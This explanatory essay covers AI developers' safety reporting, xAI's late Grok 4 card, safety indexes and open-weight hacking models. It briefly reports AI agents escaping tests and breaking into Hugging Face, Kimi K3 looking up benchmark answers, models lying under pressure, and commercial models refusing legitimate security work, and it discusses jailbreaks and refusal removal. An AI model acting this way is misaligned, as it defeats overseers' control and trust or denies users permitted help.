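When Elon Musk's company xAI released the language model Grok 4 in July 2025, researchers at rival companies asked for a public report on how xAI had tested the model for danger. Hugging Face's critics, by contrast, wanted it to delete models and put safeguards on tools.

### How system cards became expected

Developers call such an account a system card or model card. Researchers at Google, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, proposed model cards in 2018 as short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. The makers of large language models later expanded them into safety reports, which often cover whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems.

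No general law required safety reports at first, but companies had promised them. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes two sets of promises. At the White House in July 2023, several leading developers committed to publishing a report for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. xAI did not publicly join them, but it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that signed agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and inappropriate uses and to be open about their risk assessments.

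Critics of GPT-4chan had struggled to show that it had hurt anyone. Grok 4's missing system card was much easier to criticise, because anyone could check whether xAI had published it and the company had often promised to do so.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Two larger companies had already tested this expectation in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first version was experimental. Critics objected to the delay and then to how little the card contained. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was not a frontier model (one of the most capable available).

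The White House promise applied only to models that advanced the state of the art, which gave OpenAI a partial excuse. Google's excuse was weaker because it was promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model. Both excuses relied on labels the companies chose themselves.

### The release of Grok 4

xAI's chatbot, also called Grok, answers users on Musk's social network, X. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On July 8, the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) says Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI apologised. The independent developer Willison (2025) noted that the company blamed instructions missing from the set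 it had published.

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, the day after those posts. Musk told viewers it was "better than Ph.D. level" in every subject, and Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) observed that the hour-long presentation never mentioned the antisemitism. The newsletter Interconnects found that Grok 4 led all publicly available models on many tests. It was therefore the kind of model for which people expected a system card, but xAI published none.

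Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called this "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai reports his reasons in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He thought its "companion mode" would worsen users' emotional dependence on chatbots. Even DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with weak safeguards, sometimes required a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around them.

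Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major laboratories. He wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. He also noted that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI replied that the model had looked for its maker's opinions because it reasoned that an AI has none of its own, and the company changed the model's instructions.

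Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said it was "false" that the company had not tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed.

An anonymous researcher tested Grok 4 on July 10 and 11 and published the results in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). By July 15, xAI had added simple filters that appeared to block certain words, but these did not stop any of the methods in the post. The researcher spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff the next day.

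### Critics who worked for competitors

Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". People had good reason to be suspicious of the critics, since OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with xAI for customers, and OpenAI had declined to publish a card for GPT-4.1 only three months earlier. Anthropic's 2026 criticism of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, raises the same question about motives.

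Their motives matter less here because their main claim was easy to verify. Hendrycks disputed that xAI had done no testing, but not that it had published no results. Marks acknowledged that Google and OpenAI "have issues", but said that, unlike xAI, they had at least tested their models before release and documented what they found.

People outside those companies had similar concerns. Willison also noticed the missing card. Interconnects praised the model's abilities but said it had the most serious behavioural risks of any leading model since ChatGPT. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a listing for its cloud customers, warns that Microsoft found the model "less aligned" than others on the same service, with lower scores on safety tests. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, but it was also trying to sell access to Grok 4.

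### The card that came six weeks late

xAI published a card 42 days after the launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, reports tests of the model's willingness to help with crimes, its honesty, and its knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking.

| Test | Grok 4 through xAI's developer service | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 60% correct | 22.1% |
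| Finding errors in laboratory procedures (BioLP-bench) | 47% correct | 38.4% |
| Harmful requests answered | About 0% | |
| Harmful multi-step tasks answered (AgentHarm) | 14% | |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | |

The biology results justify Marks's question about safeguards. xAI wrote that it added filters against help with biological weapons because of Grok 4's strong biological capabilities. The anonymous researcher had found no meaningful safeguards at launch, so for at least several days the public could use a model that outperformed experts on these tests without the protection xAI later thought it needed. A high score on a written test does not mean that someone could use the model to build a weapon, and xAI says so in the card.

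The card supports Hendrycks's claim that xAI tested for dangerous capabilities, but does not give dates for the tests. It covers the versions available to customers in August, after xAI had added safeguards, so the near-zero rate at which those versions answered harmful requests does not show how often the model people used in July did.

The blog AI Lab Watch doubted that the rate was accurate even for August. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reported that, about a week after the card came out, Grok 4 answered a direct request for instructions on making a nerve agent, though it had stopped doing so by the time the post appeared. The blog suspected that xAI's test questions were unrealistic, perhaps because they all stated an intention to do harm. It also criticised xAI for relying on safeguards without reporting any attempt by skilled testers to break them.

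In the first version of the card, xAI said that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Grok 4's hacking ability. Within two days xAI removed the institute's name without announcing the change or updating the card's date. It kept the claim that "third-party testing" had found the model less capable than a human professional, but readers could no longer tell from the card who had done the testing.

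### A limit of one lie in two

At about the same time, xAI published a framework setting out when it would consider a model safe enough to release. xAI had issued a draft in February and promised an update within three months, but took six. Under the framework, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions and lie on fewer than half the questions in MASK.

MASK uses 1,000 questions to compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. In one example, the model is told to act as a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when asked neutrally. xAI used the result as its release threshold for the risk of losing control of a model.

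AI Lab Watch argued that the test was almost irrelevant to this risk. The test measures whether a model will lie when its instructions encourage it to, while the greater worry is a model that behaves well in tests and pursues other goals later. The blog also argued that 50% was far too high, especially since refusals and evasive answers don't count as lies.

xAI exceeded even this limit about a week later. Its new coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, lied on 71.9% of the questions. xAI argued that the risk was low because the model was less capable than Grok 4 and people would use it mainly for programming, but the framework made no exception for either reason. The company had given its critics the documents they wanted and then released a model that failed its own test.

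### Why xAI may have published

The criticism probably hastened the model card, but xAI had other reasons to publish it. On July 17, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, advised xAI to put test results in its next model cards and strengthen its draft framework (*AI Safety Index*, 2025). The European Union's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, and xAI's card mentions customers in the EU. xAI has not said which of these mattered most.

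xAI then began publishing model cards routinely. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, the company evaluated that model before release. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed on November 17, and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) on April 7. Both reused the refusal test from Grok 4, which makes the models easier to compare. But the questions are xAI's own, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they are realistic.

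The reports became longer, but they were still not mainly about safety. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated August 12, says its primary purpose is to describe the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. Results on coding, office work, engineering, research and search fill 21 pages, followed by 11 on hacking, weapons knowledge, safeguards and behaviour. The card gives researchers far more information than they had in July 2025, but it also serves as an advertisement. On August 17, xAI corrected several of the results, including those for self-harm and MASK.

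### When the law began to require reports

On December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) revised its framework and stated that it complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act, which took effect two days later, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. It made law much of the professional standard that Barak and Marks had asked xAI to meet.

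The act largely lets companies choose their own limits, and xAI kept its threshold of one lie in two. But if another model exceeds that threshold, as Grok Code Fast 1 did, the company may face action from California as well as criticism from bloggers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate developers of advanced models. In Europe, companies can sign a code of practice to show how they meet their legal obligations.

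### Sexualised images of real people

xAI's new documents did not prevent another scandal. Around the turn of 2026, people on X asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and the chatbot posted the altered pictures publicly. Some of the people pictured were minors.

Governments intervened within weeks. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. X then announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The sequence suggests that governments forced the change, much as payment companies had forced Civitai to ban likeness models. Researchers had criticised xAI's safeguards for six months, but they had no power to block Grok in a country or fine xAI.

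Some concerns remained after the restriction. On January 22, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated the chatbot's overall risk "Unacceptable" in *Grok and @grok on X* (2026). It had tested the chatbot's app, website and X account, and cited explicit sexual content and a "dismissive response to safety concerns".

System cards and frameworks had done little to address this kind of abuse. xAI's November card described filters against requests for child sexual abuse material. The December framework presented Grok's visibility on X as a safety measure, because the public could scrutinise its answers and xAI could respond quickly. But the framework was mainly about large-scale malicious use and loss of control. It quotes California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage,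 from a single incident. Undressing many women one at a time doesn't fit that definition. The EU's December 2026 ban on systems for making such images addresses the harm directly.

### Grading companies for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) turns scattered criticism into letter grades. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. They relied on public documents, journalism, test results and a survey of the companies. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in every area they reviewed and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them across reviewers in each area. It then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

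| xAI's results | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade and score | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Rank | 4th of 7 | 4th of 8 | 7th of 9 |
| Current harms | D+ | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance | C- | D | F |
| Information sharing | C+ | C | D |

Reviewers completed the July 2025 grades before xAI released Grok 4. In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with publishing a framework and sharing more about its risk assessments, but recommended more testing before release than Grok 4 had received. From July 2025 to July 2026, xAI's grade for risk assessment rose from F to D-, but its grade for information sharing fell from C+ to D, even though the company had begun publishing system cards.

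Part of the fall may reflect changes in the index, since the institute changed some reviewers and added indicators for safety incidents and military use. It may also reflect that xAI returned the institute's survey for the December edition but not for the next one, because taking part is itself an indicator. But the 2026 reviewers also found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessments, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. They found no procedure linking a threshold breach to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

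The index is a limited measure of safety. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, so a company that documents its practices well may score better than one that keeps equally good practices private. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

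Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. As evidence that they cared, he said more than half had taken part, compared with little interest at first. But the number of respondents was five in both December 2025 and July 2026, because Meta joined as xAI dropped out. The December report had urged Meta to complete the survey, so the index may have influenced Meta. It had less influence on xAI, which stopped cooperating and received its worst grade. Half of xAI's founders had left by February 2026, according to CNN (2026), but there is no clear link between their departures and the safety criticism.

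The top companies' scores hardly changed. Anthropic scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 in the three editions, and OpenAI scored 2.10, 2.31 and 2.28. A company already ahead of its competitors has little reputation to gain by improving further, even though no company has scored above a C+.

### Weaker promises from the leaders

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic had replaced its commitment to a unilateral pause with a promise to consider one, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI's framework also allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

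Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that other leading companies, including those in China, do the same under verifiable terms. There is a serious argument for these conditions, since a cautious company that pauses alone may lose its influence without preventing others from building the dangerous system. No company has agreed to go first, and the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

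When companies make conditional promises, how cautious each one is depends on its least cautious serious competitor. Grover's creators gave up their restraint in 2019 only after others had published large models, whereas companies now state in advance, in their new frameworks, that a competitor's behaviour could justify lower standards.

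## Open-weight models with hacking ability, 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system). Anthropic expected competitors to build something similar. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, describes how Anthropic nevertheless kept the model off the market and launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use it for defence.

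In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain that the company wanted to give trusted defenders a head start before attackers got similar models. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though the figure doesn't show how many had been fixed. OpenAI had no comparable benefit to point to when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

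### How researchers received the restriction

Critics of the GPT-2 decision had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Complaints about Mythos Preview focused more on how people might use the announcement against open-weight models. In his AI research newsletter, *Interconnects*, Lambert accepted that the model's stated abilities were very strong, but he objected to a new wave of arguments that the world's digital infrastructure would not be ready for an open-weight equivalent. He called this "misguided open-weight fearmongering" and thought it conflated too many unknowns.

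Others doubted how much the model added. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, which often cost more and were harder to get. The security firm Aisle, which sells a competing service, claimed that its own AI agents had outperformed Mythos in several tests. But finding a bug is only part of attacking a system, and Anthropic had been most concerned about the model's ability to build complete exploits without human help.

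### Praise for a halted release

In September, OpenAI halted the release of a new model that had fallen short in safety tests, which raised doubts about whether it would do only what a user had authorised and report accurately on what it had done. On September 29, the Science Media Centre collected comments from academics in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, said of OpenAI's decision that it was "great news that companies are willing to stop a release". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also thought OpenAI was right, but found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars with unreliable brakes. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as a small step and wanted governments to set enforceable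 rules. Barez also wanted independent oversight, because outsiders could not tell how OpenAI had reached its decision.

Such approval gives a company a reason to disclose a failed test. If researchers only criticised, the company would do better to fix the model quietly or release it and say nothing. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, because during a test that summer its AI agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face's systems, an incident Baronchelli mentioned in his comments. But the praise was brief and came with demands for regulation, so it was probably a small reward compared with the income from a new model.

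### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company normally published its models' weights, but according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it said it would delay these for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime.

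An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given a public safety justification for such a delay. The researcher, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), took it as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated in managing the risks of open weights.

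Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work well on the company's own service, but people who run the weights on their own computers can leave both out. That leaves only the trained refusals, which they can try to remove.

As with GPT-2, the delay and the warning about danger also advertised how capable the model was. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, notes that Z.ai published the model's hacking scores at launch, including the best result of any model on one test. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended. The publicity didn't immediately lift Z.ai's share price, which fell 3.6% that day, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains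 accelerate*.

Z.ai had published the previous model, GLM-5.2, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It had not announced a licence for GLM-5.3 at launch, but it released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence at about the same time. A stricter licence might have deterred companies that worry about lawsuits, but it would have done little to deter criminals.

On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai published the weights anyway, and by early September anyone could download them. The model has 753 billion parameters, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Few people could run a model that large at home, but an organised criminal group could rent the hardware.

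### What the tests found

In an assessment published on September 17, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In Anthropic's September 29 report, Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model's safeguards were weak and that its release gave malicious users significantly more ability to attack computer systems. They also acknowledged that defenders could benefit.

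In October, the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarises Anthropic's figures, which appear below with Z.ai's and Irregular's.

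| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, overall score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0%; GLM-5.2: 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% of 100 tasks | Claude Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: 0% |
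| Multi-stage attack scenarios | Irregular | 3 of 13 | Irregular's highest for an open model |

The two ExploitBench results look inconsistent because the overall score gives credit for intermediate steps, while Anthropic counted only finished exploits. GLM-5.3 finished exploits in 12% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a gap small enough to be chance. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model that scored much higher. In these tests, GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly caught up with Anthropic's April model, but not with the best models of August.

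Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about 18 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That fits what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026, when it measured leading open-weight models as four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two-week delay gave defenders about a tenth more time to prepare.

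### Moonshot removes some of the training data

Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, higher than GLM-5.2, in an assessment published by NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI. But according to The Batch, Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. In August, Kimi K3 attracted more attention when it escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

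Moonshot released K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23 and planned to publish the weights by November 4. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do.

Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

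| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of what makes a model good at programming probably also helps it exploit flaws, so a developer can't remove that ability just by deleting documents about attacks.

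The comparison with DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that also publishes weights, fits Moonshot's explanation. K3.1 Pro did slightly worse on this test than DeepSeek's open model, but would have done better without the cuts. Moonshot gave up the lead among the open models it tested, but anyone who wanted the stronger hacking model could download DeepSeek's.

Filtering training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because users can't persuade a model to reveal knowledge it never learned. Someone with the weights can still fine-tune the model on the missing material, but that takes more work and might produce a model less capable of hacking, so some researchers recommend filtering even though it is imperfect.

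### Whose opinion mattered to Moonshot

Criticism from other researchers might have influenced Moonshot. Brockman had warned about open-weight hacking models two months before K3.1 Pro came out, and Anthropic had published its report on GLM-5.3 less than four weeks before the release. Moonshot had to choose its training data before it trained the model, so it probably made that decision before Anthropic's report. The decision could still have followed Brockman's warning or the reaction to Kimi K3's escape.

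Moonshot also had political reasons for caution. In July, the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and a hacking scandal could have worsened its position in Washington. The Chinese government might also have objected. In the South China Morning Post that month, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, who thought Beijing might come to see open models with hacking abilities as too dangerous to release. But Chinese officials had strong reasons to keep supporting open models, which were central to the country's technology strategy.

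Moonshot may have found the decision fairly easy because it could give up some hacking ability and still offer its developer customers a very good programming model. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of AI programming agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot also had a reputation to protect. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, placed Moonshot and Z.ai at the top of the "reputational market" for open models and observed that Chinese laboratories took every chance to win goodwill by being more open than American ones.

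Each of these groups could have wanted the same thing, so we can't tell from the decision alone which of them Moonshot had in mind. The company announced the cuts and published the comparison, so it did expect somebody to give it credit. It is less likely to have mainly wanted to impress the researchers most worried about open weights, since a score of 81% would hardly reassure them.

### Whether researchers should oppose these releases

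The strongest reason to object before a release is that nobody can take back the weights afterwards. Newsroom America (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes researchers' efforts to build models that resist tampering. A recent preprint found that no existing method withstands every attack.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy in which some people sell access to hacked networks and others handle payments or trade in attack tools. He argues that AI agents running privately could help with many of these tasks and let one person manage several attacks at once. No AI company would see what those agents were doing.

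Defenders can use the same models, but they may benefit more slowly. A company has to find a flaw, fix it and get its customers to install the update, while an attacker needs only one customer who hasn't installed it. Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the months after Mythos Preview.

Hugging Face provided the best-known example of an open model helping a defender. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the company's staff first tried American commercial models when investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. The models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in The Batch, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol similarly refused a team's requests for security work on its own software.

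These refusals are a good argument for giving defenders better access, but companies can provide that without releasing weights. Anthropic did so with Project Glasswing, and OpenAI lets registered organisations use its strongest hacking models. However, the companies still choose who gets access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access for defensive research, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open weights let these academics study a model without the developer's approval.

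Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restrictions on American developers were unlikely to keep capable models from malicious users elsewhere. He also questioned leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considered this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. This argument is a serious objection to permanent secrecy, but a weaker one to the staged release that many experts favour.

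In a security newsletter, Lawfare reached a conclusion similar to Stoica's, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It said governments should concentrate on securing their own systems and those of private companies. That is sensible advice whatever happens to open weights, but the work takes time, so a delay of several months could be useful even if everyone eventually gets the model.

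### The interests of the critics

The most prominent critics of GLM-5.3 worked for companies that lose business to free models, much as Grok 4's critics had worked for xAI's competitors. Seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall. Lawfare relayed a claim from one anonymous source close to the Trump administration that leading American laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. *When guardrails go wrong*, another letter in The Batch, accused closed-model companies of stepping up this lobbying because open models had almost caught up.

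Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts them.

Both sides have interests at stake, which is a reason to rely on other evidence where it exists. CAISI and Irregular also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open model they had tested for hacking, which supports Anthropic's description of its abilities. Anthropic's judgement that the release significantly increased the danger is harder to check. Lambert replied on October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

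A month is a short time to find out whether anyone has used the model in an attack. Investigators may also struggle to identify which model an attacker used, because the developer has no record of how a private copy is used. The absence of known attacks is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but little evidence about the following year.

### Choosing what to ask for

Even researchers who expect deaths from open models disagree about whether to campaign against them. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 forum post, considers models that could help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing their weights would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. If such a pandemic killed 30 million people, as the post says COVID-19 did, an extra one-in-300 chance each year would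 produce that average.

The post still advises people who are mainly worried about losing control of AI not to campaign against these releases. Its author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and thinks open weights reduce that risk by helping outsiders do safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. The author also thinks a fight with supporters of open models would use up political goodwill, but would oppose releasing more capable models, such as ones that could greatly speed up AI research or spread and maintain themselves without human help.

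One commenter replied that safety researchers worked mostly on small open models and had barely used the largest ones. If so, developers could keep their most dangerous weights private without hindering safety research much. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. Another commenter thought some people should object in advance so that others would trust them if something went wrong.

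The post recommends pressing companies to keep their promises, test their models properly and remove dangerous material from the training data. Developers can accept these requests more easily than a demand never to publish weights, and the requests avoid a dispute over whether open models are good in general. Moonshot's cuts came close to what the post recommends for biology. The arguments about biology don't apply exactly to hacking, because software companies can repair a flaw within days, while protecting people from a new virus takes longer. Even so, K3.1 Pro's score suggests that researchers should ask developers to measure the effect of filtering as well as to filter.

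### People who remove the refusals

Pressure on Moonshot or Z.ai does not stop other people from altering a model after its release. Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users remove those refusals and share the altered models, often on Hugging Face. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing refusals once took time and deep expertise, but became much easier and more popular in 2026.

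The growing popularity of altered models suggests that professional disapproval restrains few of the people who want to make them. If it restrained individuals strongly, these models should have stayed rare even as they became easier to make. But we can't tell from this growth how many others held back, and the number of altered models would tend to rise anyway as companies released more models to alter. One person can also upload many versions, so a tenfold increase in models doesn't necessarily mean that ten times as many people are making them.

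Many of these users may not expect disapproval from anyone they respect. Some want fiction or frank advice, and others have legitimate security work that ordinary models refuse, as Hugging Face staff found in July. Someone who considers the refusals a defect and removes them can expect thanks.

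## What happened to the jobs and careers of the people responsible

No public record shows that Connor Leahy, Michal Kosinski, Yannic Kilcher, Daniel van Strien or Galactica's lead authors lost a job or funding because of their controversial projects.

All of these people could have lost opportunities without any public record of it, because employers seldom give the real reason for rejecting an application and researchers need not explain why they didn't invite a colleague onto a project. Their public careers show only that enough other people were still willing to work with them.

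| Person | Controversial project | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Copy of GPT-2, 2019 | Co-founded EleutherAI in 2020 and Conjecture in 2022; joined ControlAI as US director in 2026 |
| Michal Kosinski | Study of faces and sexual orientation, 2017 | Stayed at Stanford |
| Yannic Kilcher | GPT-4chan, 2022 | Co-founded Open Assistant, a free chatbot |
| Ross Taylor | Galactica, 2022 | Worked on Meta's Llama models, then co-founded the company General Reasoning |
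| Thomas Scialom | Galactica, 2022 | Led the human feedback training of Llama 2 at Meta |
| Daniel van Strien | Bluesky posts dataset, 2024 | Stayed at Hugging Face |

Leahy held back his copy of GPT-2 in 2019 partly because he didn't want to be the first to break a norm of caution. The conversations that led to that decision did not turn him against open weights in general. Thirteen months later, he co-founded EleutherAI, which set out to copy GPT-3. In June 2021, the group published GPT-J, then the largest open model of its kind, with about four times as many parameters as GPT-2. Kilcher used GPT-J to build GPT-4chan.

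He later became a prominent advocate of caution. In 2023, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he spoke at the first AI Safety Summit. He now works for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. His early open models do not seem to have counted against him there.

Kosinski continued the kind of research that had caused the outcry. In 2021, he published a study in the journal Scientific Reports on predicting people's political views from their faces.

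Kilcher's next large project, Open Assistant, relied on volunteers. Thompson (2023), in *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech*, reports that 13,500 of them helped build it in five months. The team released it in April 2023, ten months after 360 people had signed the letter condemning GPT-4chan. Many volunteers may never have heard of the letter, but clearly some people were still willing to work with Kilcher.

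Kilcher told Thompson that the harm in fake news came from distributing it, since nobody cared about 10,000 fake articles on his hard drive. By that standard, he could defend publishing GPT-4chan's weights but not his use of bots to post 30,000 messages on a public forum.

Meta had a reason to keep the Galactica team, because after ChatGPT came out it needed people who knew how to build language models. Van Strien's employer had less reason to punish him once he had apologised and removed the data himself.

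### A complaint about an "uncensored" model

In May 2023, the software engineer Eric Hartford released WizardLM-Uncensored, a chatbot he had retrained to refuse fewer requests than the original model. According to Thompson, Microsoft had laid him off in 2022, before he started the project, so the layoff could not have been a response to it.

One user complained in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion thread on the model's Hugging Face page, that Hartford could not legally distribute the model because it contained Meta's LLaMA weights. Hartford replied that Meta would have requested a takedown if it objected. He said he had meant to publish only the differences from Meta's weights, "out of respect, not legal obligation", and promised to change the files that day.

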